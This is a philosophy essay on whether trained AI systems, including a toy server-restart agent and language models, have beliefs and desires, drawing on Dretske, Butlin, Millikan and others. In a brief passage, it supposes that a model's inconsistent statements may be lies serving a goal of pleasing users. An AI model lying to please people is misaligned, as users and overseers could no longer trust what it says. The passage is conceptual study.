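Goldstein and Levinstein begin with games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can reason about other players, but a change of offer alone seems compatible with several aims.

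Their stronger evidence comes from coding agents, language models with access to files and software tools. These agents break an objective into smaller tasks, write and debug code across many files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. A desire to meet the user's specification explains all these steps, including the changes of plan, and it is hard to see what simpler tendency would do so.

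They also give reasons for caution. The user's prompt sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and Raphaël Millière has argued that current alignment training produces shallow tendencies that depend on how a prompt is worded. The first reason seems the least troubling. An employee's goal of finishing a report may also come from someone else, and we explain the employee's work by a further desire to do what the job requires. In a language model, a general tendency to carry out requests could serve as that further desire, and post-training is a likely cause of that tendency.

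Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability, since a small change in wording can change what a model does. They offer two replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the sessions, and the model's differing statements may sometimes be lies. They leave open whether language models' dispositions to act are robust enough for desire.

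A later experiment gives more precise evidence of coherence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a yes-or-no decision. They then tested whether they could predict held-back answers from one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

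For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some decisions came in three equivalent forms. A model might read that it should act if the probability exceeded 33%, that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet gained two points if the event occurred and lost one otherwise. Weaker models often acted at different probabilities depending on the form. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested this way, which also came closest to the threshold it was supposed to use.

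This is good evidence for something like stable belief, but it shows less about desire, because the prompts supplied the payoffs. It suggests that strong models can adopt whatever payoffs a prompt assigns, which again points to a general tendency to follow instructions. The decisions were also single choices rather than long plans, so the coding agents remain the better evidence about plans.

To compare sessions, Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then sampled repeated probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in estimates within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, which gives some support to assigning beliefs to sessions. But estimates from one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, so the frozen weights contribute something stable too.

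### Circularity and rival explanations

Stalnaker's definitions have the same structure as the belief rule and the desire rule. To find out what an agent would bring about if its beliefs were true, we need to know what the beliefs are about. Without the clause "if its beliefs were true", an agent would count as wanting whatever it actually brings about, so a man who keeps missing his train because he trusts an old timetable would count as wanting to miss it.

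Interpretivists accept that beliefs and desires must be attributed together, and look for the combination that best explains the behaviour. Like the two rules, this approach withstands the circularity objection, but several combinations may explain the behaviour equally well.

Interpretivism handles the restart agent better than the two rules did. A rational agent that wanted only for restart commands to go out would send them all the time, but this one does nothing unless the page is red. The demand for rationality therefore excludes that reading, although a preference for packages on which most beliefs are true would favour it by itself. The same preference excludes the saboteur reading.

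Another reading also passes both tests. Suppose a restart also refreshes the status page, so that even a mistaken red page clears. The agent might then want red pages to clear, and S might be the belief that the page is red. This reading predicts every restart and every failure to restart as well as a desire to end outages does. If anything, the behavioural version favours this reading, because it makes S true all 400 times rather than 392, and because restarts clear the page more reliably than they end outages.

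The eight mistaken restarts are failures if the agent wants outages to end, but successes if it wants pages to clear. The training reward distinguished these two desires, because each of these restarts earned −1, but the behavioural version no longer uses the reward as a source of content. The agent frozen after one update is also hard to interpret. It restarts at 56% of red pages, so we could describe it as wanting to end outages and often failing, or as having only a weak inclination to end them. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for noisy choices, but which choices count as noise depends on what we take the agent to be trying to do.

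If the agent could also clear the page without touching the server, its choice between the two actions would help rule out some packages. The restart agent has no such option, and its single weight doesn't determine what it would choose if it did. A coding agent has many options, so its behaviour can rule out many more packages, which makes the behavioural version more plausible for language models than for the restart agent.

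Different combinations of belief and desire can still explain the same behavior. Suppose a model says that an event has a 40% chance but refuses a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The model may actually believe that the chance is 30%, which would make refusing right. Or it may believe what it says but treat losses as twice as bad as equal gains, so that it needs a chance above 50%. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain why models sometimes treat bets differently. The problem is general. If we use only the yes-or-no decisions, we can raise the log-odds of every belief and every threshold for action by the same amount without changing any prediction. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by tying their hidden number to the probabilities a model states.

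Experimenters can offer people money to encourage honest answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. They recommend looking for beliefs inside the network instead, in states that are accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used to produce the output. If such methods fixed what the beliefs were about without mentioning desires, the desire rule could then supply the desires without circularity. But a belief's truth condition would no longer depend on the desires it serves, so this answer rejects premise 1 and gives up success semantics. It also helps little with the restart agent, because someone could inspect S and θ completely and still not learn whether the agent aims at servers or pages.

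### Nanay's success semantics for the antecedents of action

Nanay restricts success semantics to the action-guiding states he calls "pragmatic representations". To pick up an apple, for example, you need to represent roughly where it is, how large it is and how much it weighs. These states differ from beliefs. If you put on goggles that shift everything to the left, you will at first throw a basketball to the left of the basket, but with practice you will throw straight. When you take the goggles off, you have to learn to throw straight again. Nanay argues that your beliefs about the basket stay the same during this relearning, while the state that guides your arm changes.

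For pragmatic representations, Nanay also requires only that success be more likely, not that it be guaranteed. Such a representation is correct under the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Reaching for an apple is part of grasping it, so the definition uses the largest action that the representation makes more likely to succeed in this way. If the apple explodes when you touch it, the grasp fails, but that doesn't make the representation incorrect.

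This helps with an earlier problem, that the original belief rule made S the belief that the server is down *and that a restart would revive it*. If the truth of a belief need only make success more likely, "the server is down" is enough. But the weaker standard also allows "the server is down and today is Tuesday", because reviving the server is more likely if that is true than if it is false. The definition therefore needs some further way to exclude irrelevant additions.

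It doesn't remove the need for desire either, because we still have to decide which action S guides. If the action is restarting the server, restarting a working server succeeds completely, and the content of S includes nothing about outages. S is about the server being down if the action is ending an outage, and about the server working if the action is interrupting service.

Nanay's treatment of a similar case suggests the thinnest of these answers. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. Nanay says that the same pragmatic representation guides slapping either "man", because the movement is the same and the representation covers only things like the position of the face. The restart agent likewise sends the same command to a dead server and to a working one. A state that guided this command would represent how to send it, not whether there was any reason to.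 Nanay can accept this, since he leaves other mental states to other theories, but then the content we were trying to explain is also left to those theories.

### Forward-looking functions

Functions offer another way to get a standard of success from the present. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories discussed below, a state's content depends on its function. Most of these theories derive functions from past selection or learning, but forward-looking theories derive them from what a thing would contribute now.

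Hundertmark examines two theories of function. In work on pragmatic representations, Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so even a heart that has stopped has the function of pumping blood. Timothy Schroeder, who also helped to develop the reward theory of desire, derives functions from regulation, in which a system uses feedback to reduce the difference between its present state and a goal state. On this view, a state represents prey if a system regulates it to correspond to the presence of prey.

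Neither theory straightforwardly gives S the content we want. The restart agent has no offspring, so we would have to replace fitness with something like continued use. Information about outages would keep the agent in use if its operators wanted outages to end, but operators who wanted interruptions would keep it for the opposite reason. The operators would then determine S's content, much as Ada and Bruno did. On Schroeder's theory, only the status page could regulate S, since no part of the frozen agent corrects S when the page is wrong, so S would be about the page.

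Hundertmark's objection is more general. Both theories require a system to have certain dispositions, and whether it shows them depends on the rest of its body and its environment, which leads to a dilemma.

If the system's actual body and surroundings count, the system loses content too easily. Darkness or a blindfold would stop the visual system from correcting its states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would represent nothing, although people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no possible mates or with badly broken bones might be unable to do anything to improve its fitness. It would then have no pragmatic representations and so, by Nanay's own account of action, could not act. Similarly, if a restart agent were connected to a server with a failed disk, nothing it did could help, so S would stop being about the server, even though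 we wanted to say that S was true and the restart failed.

Alternatively, the theory could count only standard conditions. The darkness or the failed disk would then prevent a disposition from showing without removing it, just as the cling film stops the sugar from dissolving. But the theory must then explain which conditions are standard. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible answer is a body and environment in which everything works as designed. What something is designed to do depends on its history, which in biology means natural selection, so the theory is no longer forward-looking.

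Hundertmark considers three replies. A defender could accept that content comes and goes with circumstances, but Hundertmark thinks this fits neither our intuitions nor the role representations are supposed to play. A defender could also try to explain standard conditions without mentioning history, but Hundertmark thinks nobody has yet done this satisfactorily. The reply he finds most promising assigns functions to *types* of state, so that a damaged individual keeps the function of its type. This requires a way to decide which individuals belong to the same type, and Nanay rejected historical theories partly because he thought they couldn't do this without circularity.

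A deployed model's standard conditions could also be defined without reference to its training, as the conditions its operators now intend it to work in. These are often easy to find out. But if the operators changed their intentions, the content of S would change without any change in the agent or its server.

The behavioural version of desire faces the same dilemma, because what the restart agent reliably brings about also depends on its surroundings. If the actual surroundings count, an agent connected to a server with a failed disk does not tend to end outages and so does not desire to end them. If only standard surroundings count, the obvious choice is the surroundings in which training gave the agent its tendency to restart.

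## Past reward as the source of a present goal

The historical reading denies premise 3, the claim that a reward can give a desire its satisfaction condition only while the reward can still reinforce the model's behaviour. On this reading, the reward sets a standard during training that still applies to what the frozen model does. Many standards outlast whatever set them. For example, a spare key is still for opening a particular door after the locksmith has retired, and it fails if it jams. But the locksmith intended the key for that door, whereas a training reward is only a number. The historical reading therefore has to explain how past rewards could set a lasting standard without relying on someone's intentions.

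### Dretske on triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* offers such an explanation. It distinguishes the triggering cause of a behaviour, which sets it off, from the structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the reason someone connected the thermostat to the garage door and not to the air conditioner. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in hot weather. In the abstract of *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske applies the distinction to computers, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's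 movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

In an animal, learning can do what the owner did with the wires. Dretske's account has four steps:

1. An internal state C indicates a condition F, which means roughly that C occurs when F holds and not otherwise. For example, some state in a rat's brain indicates that a light is on.
2. When C occurs and the animal makes a movement M, a reward follows, but only because F holds. The rat gets food if it presses a lever while the light is on.
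3. C comes to cause M, and it does so *because* C indicated F. If C had occurred at random, pressing the lever would not have paid off and the connection would not have formed.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so represents F. If C later occurs without F, it has failed in its function and misrepresents the world.

None of these steps requires the rewards to continue. As long as C still causes M, the fact that C used to indicate F can explain why it does.

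Lockery and Stich compare this account with what biologists know about learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon. Experimenters activated one of the siphon's sensory neurons and shocked the animal's tail at about the same time. Afterwards, that neuron produced a stronger gill response, while a neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. The training strengthened an existing connection rather than creating a new one. Lockery and Stich think this is enough for Dretske, since what matters is why this connection became strong and others did not.

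In the restart agent, the weight θ plays the part of that connection. After freezing, a red page triggers S and S triggers a restart. To find the structuring cause, we have to ask why θ is high. Let q be the proportion of red pages at which the server is down, and p the probability of a restart. With a baseline of zero, the average change in θ at a red page is

α p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The last factor is the average reward for a restart. In training it was 0.96, so θ tended to rise. If the server had been down at only 30% of red pages, the factor would have been −0.4 and θ would have tended to fall. So S causes restarts because S usually occurred during outages. This explanation still holds after the agent is frozen.

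S doesn't meet Dretske's own standard for indicating outages. Ludwig (1993) reports in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that C indicates F only if the probability of F given C is 1, assuming fixed background conditions. Dretske (1983) defends the same standard for carrying information in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that F and the information that G, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that both hold. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link met that threshold. By Dretske's standard, S indicated only that the page was red, not that there was an outage, because the page was wrong eight times.

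Dretske could count a wrong page as a failure of the background conditions, like a weak spring in a voltmeter. It seems better to relax the standard, because the wrong pages occurred in training and affected θ. The formula shows that θ tends to rise whenever q is above one half, and step 3 requires only that the correlation explain the connection.

Dretske might not have welcomed this application. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's book had discussed learning in neural networks. The restart agent is artificial, but no programmer chose the final value of θ.

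### Objections to Dretske's account

A state usually indicates many things, and Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's appeal to function doesn't determine which one the state represents. Their example is a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies and a few monarchs look the same but taste fine, and the same internal state makes the bird avoid all these butterflies, foul or not. By Dretske's rule, the state represents only foul-tasting monarchs, since only those led the bird to learn avoidance. By the same rule, if food followed only some flashes of the light, the rat's state would represent only those flashes, even though the rat can't tell them from the others and presses the lever at every flash. Lockery and Stich find this implausible. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong.

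Success semantics implies that the supposedly implausible answer is right. Ramsey's chicken believed that the caterpillars were poisonous, not that they had a certain appearance. Similarly, the rat's state is true when pressing the lever would bring food. When the light flashes but pressing would not bring food, the rat presses because it is mistaken. For the restart agent, this agrees with the belief rule, under which S is about the server, not the page.

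Another difficulty is that human beliefs can differ in ways that could not affect any reward. Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta, but not that it would be good to marry his mother. Because Jocasta was his mother, any reward for marrying Jocasta would also have been a reward for marrying his mother. S is too simple for such differences to matter, but some states of a language model may be complex enough. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, though he thinks that parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

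Ludwig objects that a single belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. If I believe you insulted me, I may insult you back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. If learning connected C to M, that doesn't explain why C now causes something quite different. The restart agent avoids this objection because S has only one effect. But a state in a language model might influence thousands of outputs, some of which never occurred in training.

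Dretske could reply that learning gives C a role in combination with other states. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this, because whether a stimulus reinforces an animal depends on what reaches its body, not on the distant condition that C indicates. This doubt is weaker for a trained model. The restart agent's reward came from a test of the distant server, and in a larger network one reward can adjust many weights together, including those that determine how states combine. But that doesn't guarantee that each state acquires its own content.

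Ludwig also argues that Dretske's contents don't explain behaviour, though the theory was mainly meant to show how they do. On Dretske's account, C represents F if C causes some movement because C indicated F. So to say that C causes a movement M because it represents F is to say that C causes M because *C causes some movement because C indicated F*. The past indication is the whole explanation, and the fact that it explains the movement adds nothing. If we try to avoid this by identifying content with past indication alone, almost everything has content, since almost anything that lasts has indicated something.

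The argument seems sound, but it is compatible with the historical reading. On that reading, past reward fixes what S is about, but that fact about S need not help cause the restart. Dretske answered Ludwig that a belief's content points to the features that really explain the behaviour, and Ludwig replied that we might as well mention those features directly. That is a fair objection to a theory of explanation, but for a theory of truth conditions it is enough that the content points to those features.

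Ludwig adds that we would readily explain people's actions by their reasons even if those people had existed for only five minutes. This shows that we don't usually have learning histories in mind when we give reasons, but it doesn't establish what gives the reasons their content.

Dretske's view of desire poses a more serious problem for using his account against premise 3. According to Ludwig, Dretske identified a "pure" desire for an outcome with the tendency for a connection to form when the movement leads to that outcome. Freezing removes this tendency, just as it removed Whyte's reinforcement. S could therefore keep its content while the agent lost its desire for outages to end. On Dretske's account, the truth condition of S would then depend on a desire that S used to serve, which gives up premise 1 if that premise is about present desires. To keep premise 1 and deny only premise 3,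 we need a goal that the frozen agent still has.

### Butlin's account of goals

Butlin's account of such goals starts from the objection that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets them. It learned from correctly labeled images, and training connected a pattern of activity in it to the label "panda" because that pattern occurred with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Sorting images is its function, just as pumping blood is a heart's function, and having a function isn't enough to make something an agent.

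For Butlin, AlexNet differs from an agent because its training was not sensitive to what its outputs led to. Its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. An agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs for their instrumental value, meaning their contribution to later success. This requires a learning process that responds to how outputs change later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. Outputs that result from such a process are actions, and a system that performs them has a goal.

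Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level with a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ determines how much weight later rewards get.

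Suppose a restart agent must first save its users' work, which earns nothing, and then restart the server, which earns 1. All estimates begin at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. On the first run, the estimate for restarting rises to 0.5 and the estimate for saving stays at 0. On the second run, saving leads to a state whose best estimate is 0.5, so the error for saving is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and its estimate rises to 0.225. The agent learns to save the work because saving leads to the restart, which earns reward.

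Butlin also counts systems that learn by Monte Carlo control as agents. This method averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, without tracking which states the action led to. But he excludes most programs for "bandit" problems, in which the program repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. Such a program learns which option gives the most reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

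The original restart agent is much like a bandit program. A restart does change the server, but training credited each restart only with its immediate result, so the agent never learned to do one thing for the sake of another. By Butlin's standard, it probably had no goal even before the developers froze it. The version that saves its users' work first has a better claim to having a goal, and would have that claim even if the developers had trained it with Williams's rule, provided that the final reward counted towards both actions.

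Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs did not affect their inputs during training. But in post-training that rewards whole responses, each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so the model can learn to write one thing because of what that lets it write later. Such training seems to meet Butlin's conditions. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

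### Whether a frozen system is still an agent

Butlin considers a system that engineers train until it performs well enough and then freeze, so that it runs without further learning. One approach defines agents by their capacity to learn outputs for their instrumental value. By this definition, an untrained system that acts at random is already an agent, and a skilled one stops being an agent when engineers freeze it. The other approach defines agents as systems that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right history of learning. A system then becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains an agent after freezing.

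Butlin finds the capacity approach somewhat attractive but prefers the historical one for two reasons. First, the historical approach allows an agent's history to supply the standards by which its activity succeeds or fails. Second, it begins with actions, and Butlin thinks we need a theory of action anyway, since agents are interesting because they perform actions, and not everything an agent does is an action.

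The appeal to standards is weak against premise 3, since anyone who accepts that premise denies that history alone can supply a current standard. The appeal to action is more persuasive. Suppose a frozen Atari player moves left to reach a place where it can score. It moves left because such moves led to higher scores in training, and that explanation is still true after freezing. The capacity approach implies that an untrained program pressing buttons at random is an agent and this player is not, which seems backwards.

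Butlin also discusses defining actions by the reasoning just before them, which would make a long history unnecessary. This definition has trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, because DQN does little more reasoning about each output than AlexNet does. The objection is weaker for recent language models, which often write out long chains of reasoning before they act. But to identify the goal of such reasoning, we would have to know what the reasoning is about, which a theory of content is supposed to explain.

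### From a goal to a truth condition

Butlin's paper is not about representation. Even if a frozen system is still an agent, it doesn't follow that any of its internal states has a truth condition. To show that one does, we also need premises about what the system's goal is and how that goal relates to belief.

Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward. If we take this literally, the agent's goal is *reward*, and under the belief rule S is the belief that a restart would lead to reward. Once the developers stop assigning rewards, that belief is false at every red page, even when the restart ends an outage. To avoid this result, a defender of the historical reading has to assume that the goal is the outcome the reward depended on, namely the end of an outage. This assumption is plausible because the training process calculated the reward from a test of the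 server, but Butlin's account of agency doesn't establish it.

The goal must also function as a desire, because the belief rule needs a desire that combines with S to cause the restart. Butlin describes a goal more broadly, as a standard for a whole system's activity, and distinguishes it from a goal that a person has in mind. The best candidate for the desire is θ, or the larger set of weights in the version that saves users' work first. These weights now make S lead to a restart, and past reward explains why they do. We can therefore say their satisfaction condition is the outcome for which training strengthened them.

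With these additions, the belief rule gives S the truth condition that the server is down, if we set aside obstacles such as a failed disk. Premises 1 and 2 remain, and premise 3 is false. The result doesn't depend on whether Ada or Bruno would train the agent next, because neither shaped its current weights.

### The learning period

Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had already placed the source of content in the past, although its theory relied less on behaviour. It started from the problem of how beliefs can be false when information, as he defined it, cannot. In his summary of the book, Dretske compares beliefs to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because that is the information it was designed to carry, even if a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Learning gives structures in the brain a similar role without a designer. A teacher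 shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", that structure still means *bird*, so the belief is false.

Content is therefore fixed during a learning period, and error becomes possible afterwards. Dretske recognised that the lessons alone might not show what the child had learned. For example, every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water has also been responding to things that contain oxygen. He proposed testing the child with rust or air. The child doesn't call these water, so oxygen did not cause the earlier responses.

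One of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's two objections in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) was that nothing principled separates the learning period from what follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time before they settle on the right one, and perhaps people never stop learning. Robert Cummins's *Covariance III*, a chapter on Dretske, adds that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever identifying them perfectly. If only a period of perfect performance counts as learning, there may be no learning periods.

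Fodor's other objection applies even if the boundary is clear. Suppose a student finishes learning to recognise dogs and immediately sees a fox, which activates the same internal state. Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But if the fox had appeared just before training ended, it would have activated the state too. We could therefore say that the student had learned to recognise *dogs or foxes*, and that the state is true of the fox. It doesn't help to reply that the teacher meant to teach the student about dogs, because the theory would then explain the student's thoughts by assuming the teacher's.

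Dretske's own test with rust and air strengthens this objection, because it relies on how the child would respond to samples that were not in the lessons. If such responses help determine what the child learned, it seems that the student's response to the fox should also help determine what the student learned. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

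### The boundary that freezing supplies

Freezing the weights partly answers the objection about the boundary. A reward can change θ only until the developers freeze the weights. They may choose the date because their budget has run out, but the boundary is still real and exact.

However, the boundary marks when learning stopped, which may not be when it succeeded. The agent frozen after one successful restart has an equally sharp boundary. It restarts the server at 56% of red pages, compared with 50% before training, so learning accounts for only about one in nine of its restarts. It would be strange if this settled the content of S for good. Butlin's idea that systems become agents gradually suggests, more plausibly, that content becomes more definite as learning explains more of the agent's behavior. If so, the historical reading doesn't need a sharp boundary. Freezing doesn't answer Cummins's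 worry about perfection either, since the eight wrong pages all occurred before it.

Freezing the model doesn't answer the objection about the fox. Suppose the first red page after freezing is wrong, and S becomes active although the server is working. S would also have become active if the same page had appeared just before freezing, because freezing doesn't change any weights. We might suspect that the student's memory or attention had changed after training, but freezing rules out such a change in the model. We also don't need to imagine what would have happened in training, because S did become active at all eight wrong pages there. If its content were whatever activated it during the learning period, S would be about the page after all.

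The reward gives a better answer than the boundary. Red pages activated S whether or not the server was down, but only restarts during outages helped raise θ. For the student, the question is then whether training would have rewarded the answer "dog" when the student saw a fox, not whether the fox would have activated the state. For the restart agent, using the reward this way doesn't rely on a teacher's intentions. The developers had reasons for building the test, but once it was running, its result determined the reward regardless of what they were thinking.

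This answer relies on the connection between S and behaviour, so it belongs with Dretske's 1988 account and not with the learning period. Dretske had already moved towards functions between the two books. Cummins discusses an example from Dretske's 1986 paper, about marine bacteria with tiny magnets inside them. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down, away from the oxygen in surface water, which would kill them. A bacterium moved there from the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they have indicated the wrong direction, but if it is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

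Dretske thought that only a more complex creature would clearly be capable of error. Suppose an internal state responds to both a magnet and a temperature sensor, and so correlates more consistently with oxygen-free water than with either cue. Dretske rejected the reading on which the state represents *a magnetic signal or a change of temperature*, because a creature that learns can acquire new cues. The state therefore has no fixed list of cues to represent, whereas the oxygen-free water stays the same as the cues change.

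A frozen model cannot acquire new cues. If S responded to red pages and to complaints from users, freezing would fix that list, and S might seem to represent *a red page or a complaint*. Dretske's reply could still apply if the model had gained and lost cues during training while the rewarded outcome stayed the same, because the outcome would explain its behaviour better than any list of cues. But the restart agent has only ever had one cue, so the only reason to say that S is about the server is that the reward depended on the server's state and not on the colour of the page.

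## Past reward compared with selection history in teleosemantics

Biologists face a similar question when they say what a body part is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The most common explanation of the difference is historical. A feature's selected-effects function is the past effect that explains why it exists or persists. Past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and that is why there are still hearts (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The noise did not help animals survive or reproduce.

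A feature can keep a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Functions therefore allow for false beliefs, as they did in Dretske's account.

Most defenders of teleosemantics accept that functions can come from an individual's learning as well as from natural selection. The weight θ in the restart agent seems to have the function of ending outages, because training strengthened it for doing so. Freezing θ doesn't change this history, so teleosemantics doesn't need premise 3, the claim that a reward must still be able to reinforce the behaviour.

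### Millikan, Papineau and Shea

In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, every representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger at that place and time, because that is what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. In the restart agent, the part that reads the page produces S, and the part that issues restarts consumes it. Restarts earned a positive reward only when S coincided with an outage, so S means that the server is down.

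Millikan's theory may also help with the problem that S seemed to mean not only that the server is down but also that a restart would revive it. Every success in training depended on a working disk, just as every frog's meal depended on oxygen in the air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of Millikan's interpreters would exclude such conditions because they aren't specific to the representation. There is oxygen whether or not the frog sees an insect, and the disk normally works whether or not the page is red. This reply doesn't seem to require a history of selection, so success semantics could borrow it by excluding conditions that usually hold even when S is inactive.

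On this kind of theory, a representation can even be false most of the time. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call still means that there is an eagle, because looking up is useful only when there is one. False alarms do little harm, while missing an eagle could be fatal.

The restart agent shows the same pattern if we change the reward for a pointless restart from −1 to −0.1. A restart at a red page then earns q − 0.1(1 − q) on average, where q is the proportion of red pages that are correct. This is positive if q is above about 0.09. Even if only 20% of red pages were correct, the average would be 0.12, and training would tend to raise θ. S would be false at four red pages out of five but would still mean that the server is down. Dretske's theory could not allow this,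 because it required S to be a reliable sign of outages.

Papineau's own theory combines the belief rule with a historical account of desire, on which a desire is satisfied by the result for which evolution or individual learning favoured it. Beliefs have no characteristic results of their own, so Papineau says selection favours them "at one remove", for helping desires achieve their results.

Papineau rejects the alternative of defining desire by reinforcement. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet he has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. Because people can work out how to get what they want, success need not reinforce the means they used. If Papineau is right, a desire can keep its satisfaction condition when success no longer reinforces anything.

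Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory doesn't require a strict division between producers and consumers, which makes it easier to apply to networks whose parts don't separate cleanly. Shea looks for outcomes that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. The system must produce these outcomes using internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, for example by carrying information about it. It must also produce them robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also responds to changes in light barely passes.

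The restart agent seems to fail as well, because it responds only to red pages. On Shea's theory, S would then represent nothing, whatever its history. If the agent also responded to complaints from users, there would be a stronger case that S represents something. A language model passes this part of the test much more easily, since it can detect an outage from many different sentences.

### The argument from preference tuning

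Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these ideas to language models in the revised version of their paper. They ask whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own or only the meaning human readers give them. They take two requirements from existing theories. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have the function of carrying that information for the system to use.

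They think language models meet the first requirement because people's dealings with the world shape the text that models learn from. This connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their connection to it is indirect too. The requirement about function is harder to meet. A model that learns to predict text succeeds if it predicts the right next word, and nothing outside the text is part of that standard.

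Preference tuning, a common form of post-training, can add a different standard. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a second model, whose scores serve as the training reward. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they use the pairs directly to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

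Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy case starts with a model that can follow instructions but has had no special training in accuracy. Judges rank its responses only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain, and DPO adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose two responses name different cities as the capital of Australia, and the judges prefer the one that names Canberra. An internal state that carries the right information helps the model produce that response, so tuning strengthens that state's influence. On this argument, the state acquires the function of carrying that information *because* doing so led to true statements.

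The model need not become perfectly accurate. If it later names the wrong city, its states can still have failed to perform their function, just as S fails at a wrong page. But Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to subjects where the tuning emphasised accuracy. The toy case also assumes that the judges prefer true answers, not just answers they believe.

DPO is a slightly awkward case for the historical reading of desire. It trains on preferences between responses and never assigns a number to a single response, so strictly there is no training reward to be the source of the desire. This seems a small difficulty, since those preferences can also explain why the weights now favour a certain outcome. A historical theory could count them alongside rewards.

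Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive without the tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate question from how impressive its outputs are. Many simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a more complicated system might have none. The reply seems right. Anyone who thinks past reward fixes a model's desires needs it too, because on that view a short period of reward could give truth conditions to states that the reward barely changed.

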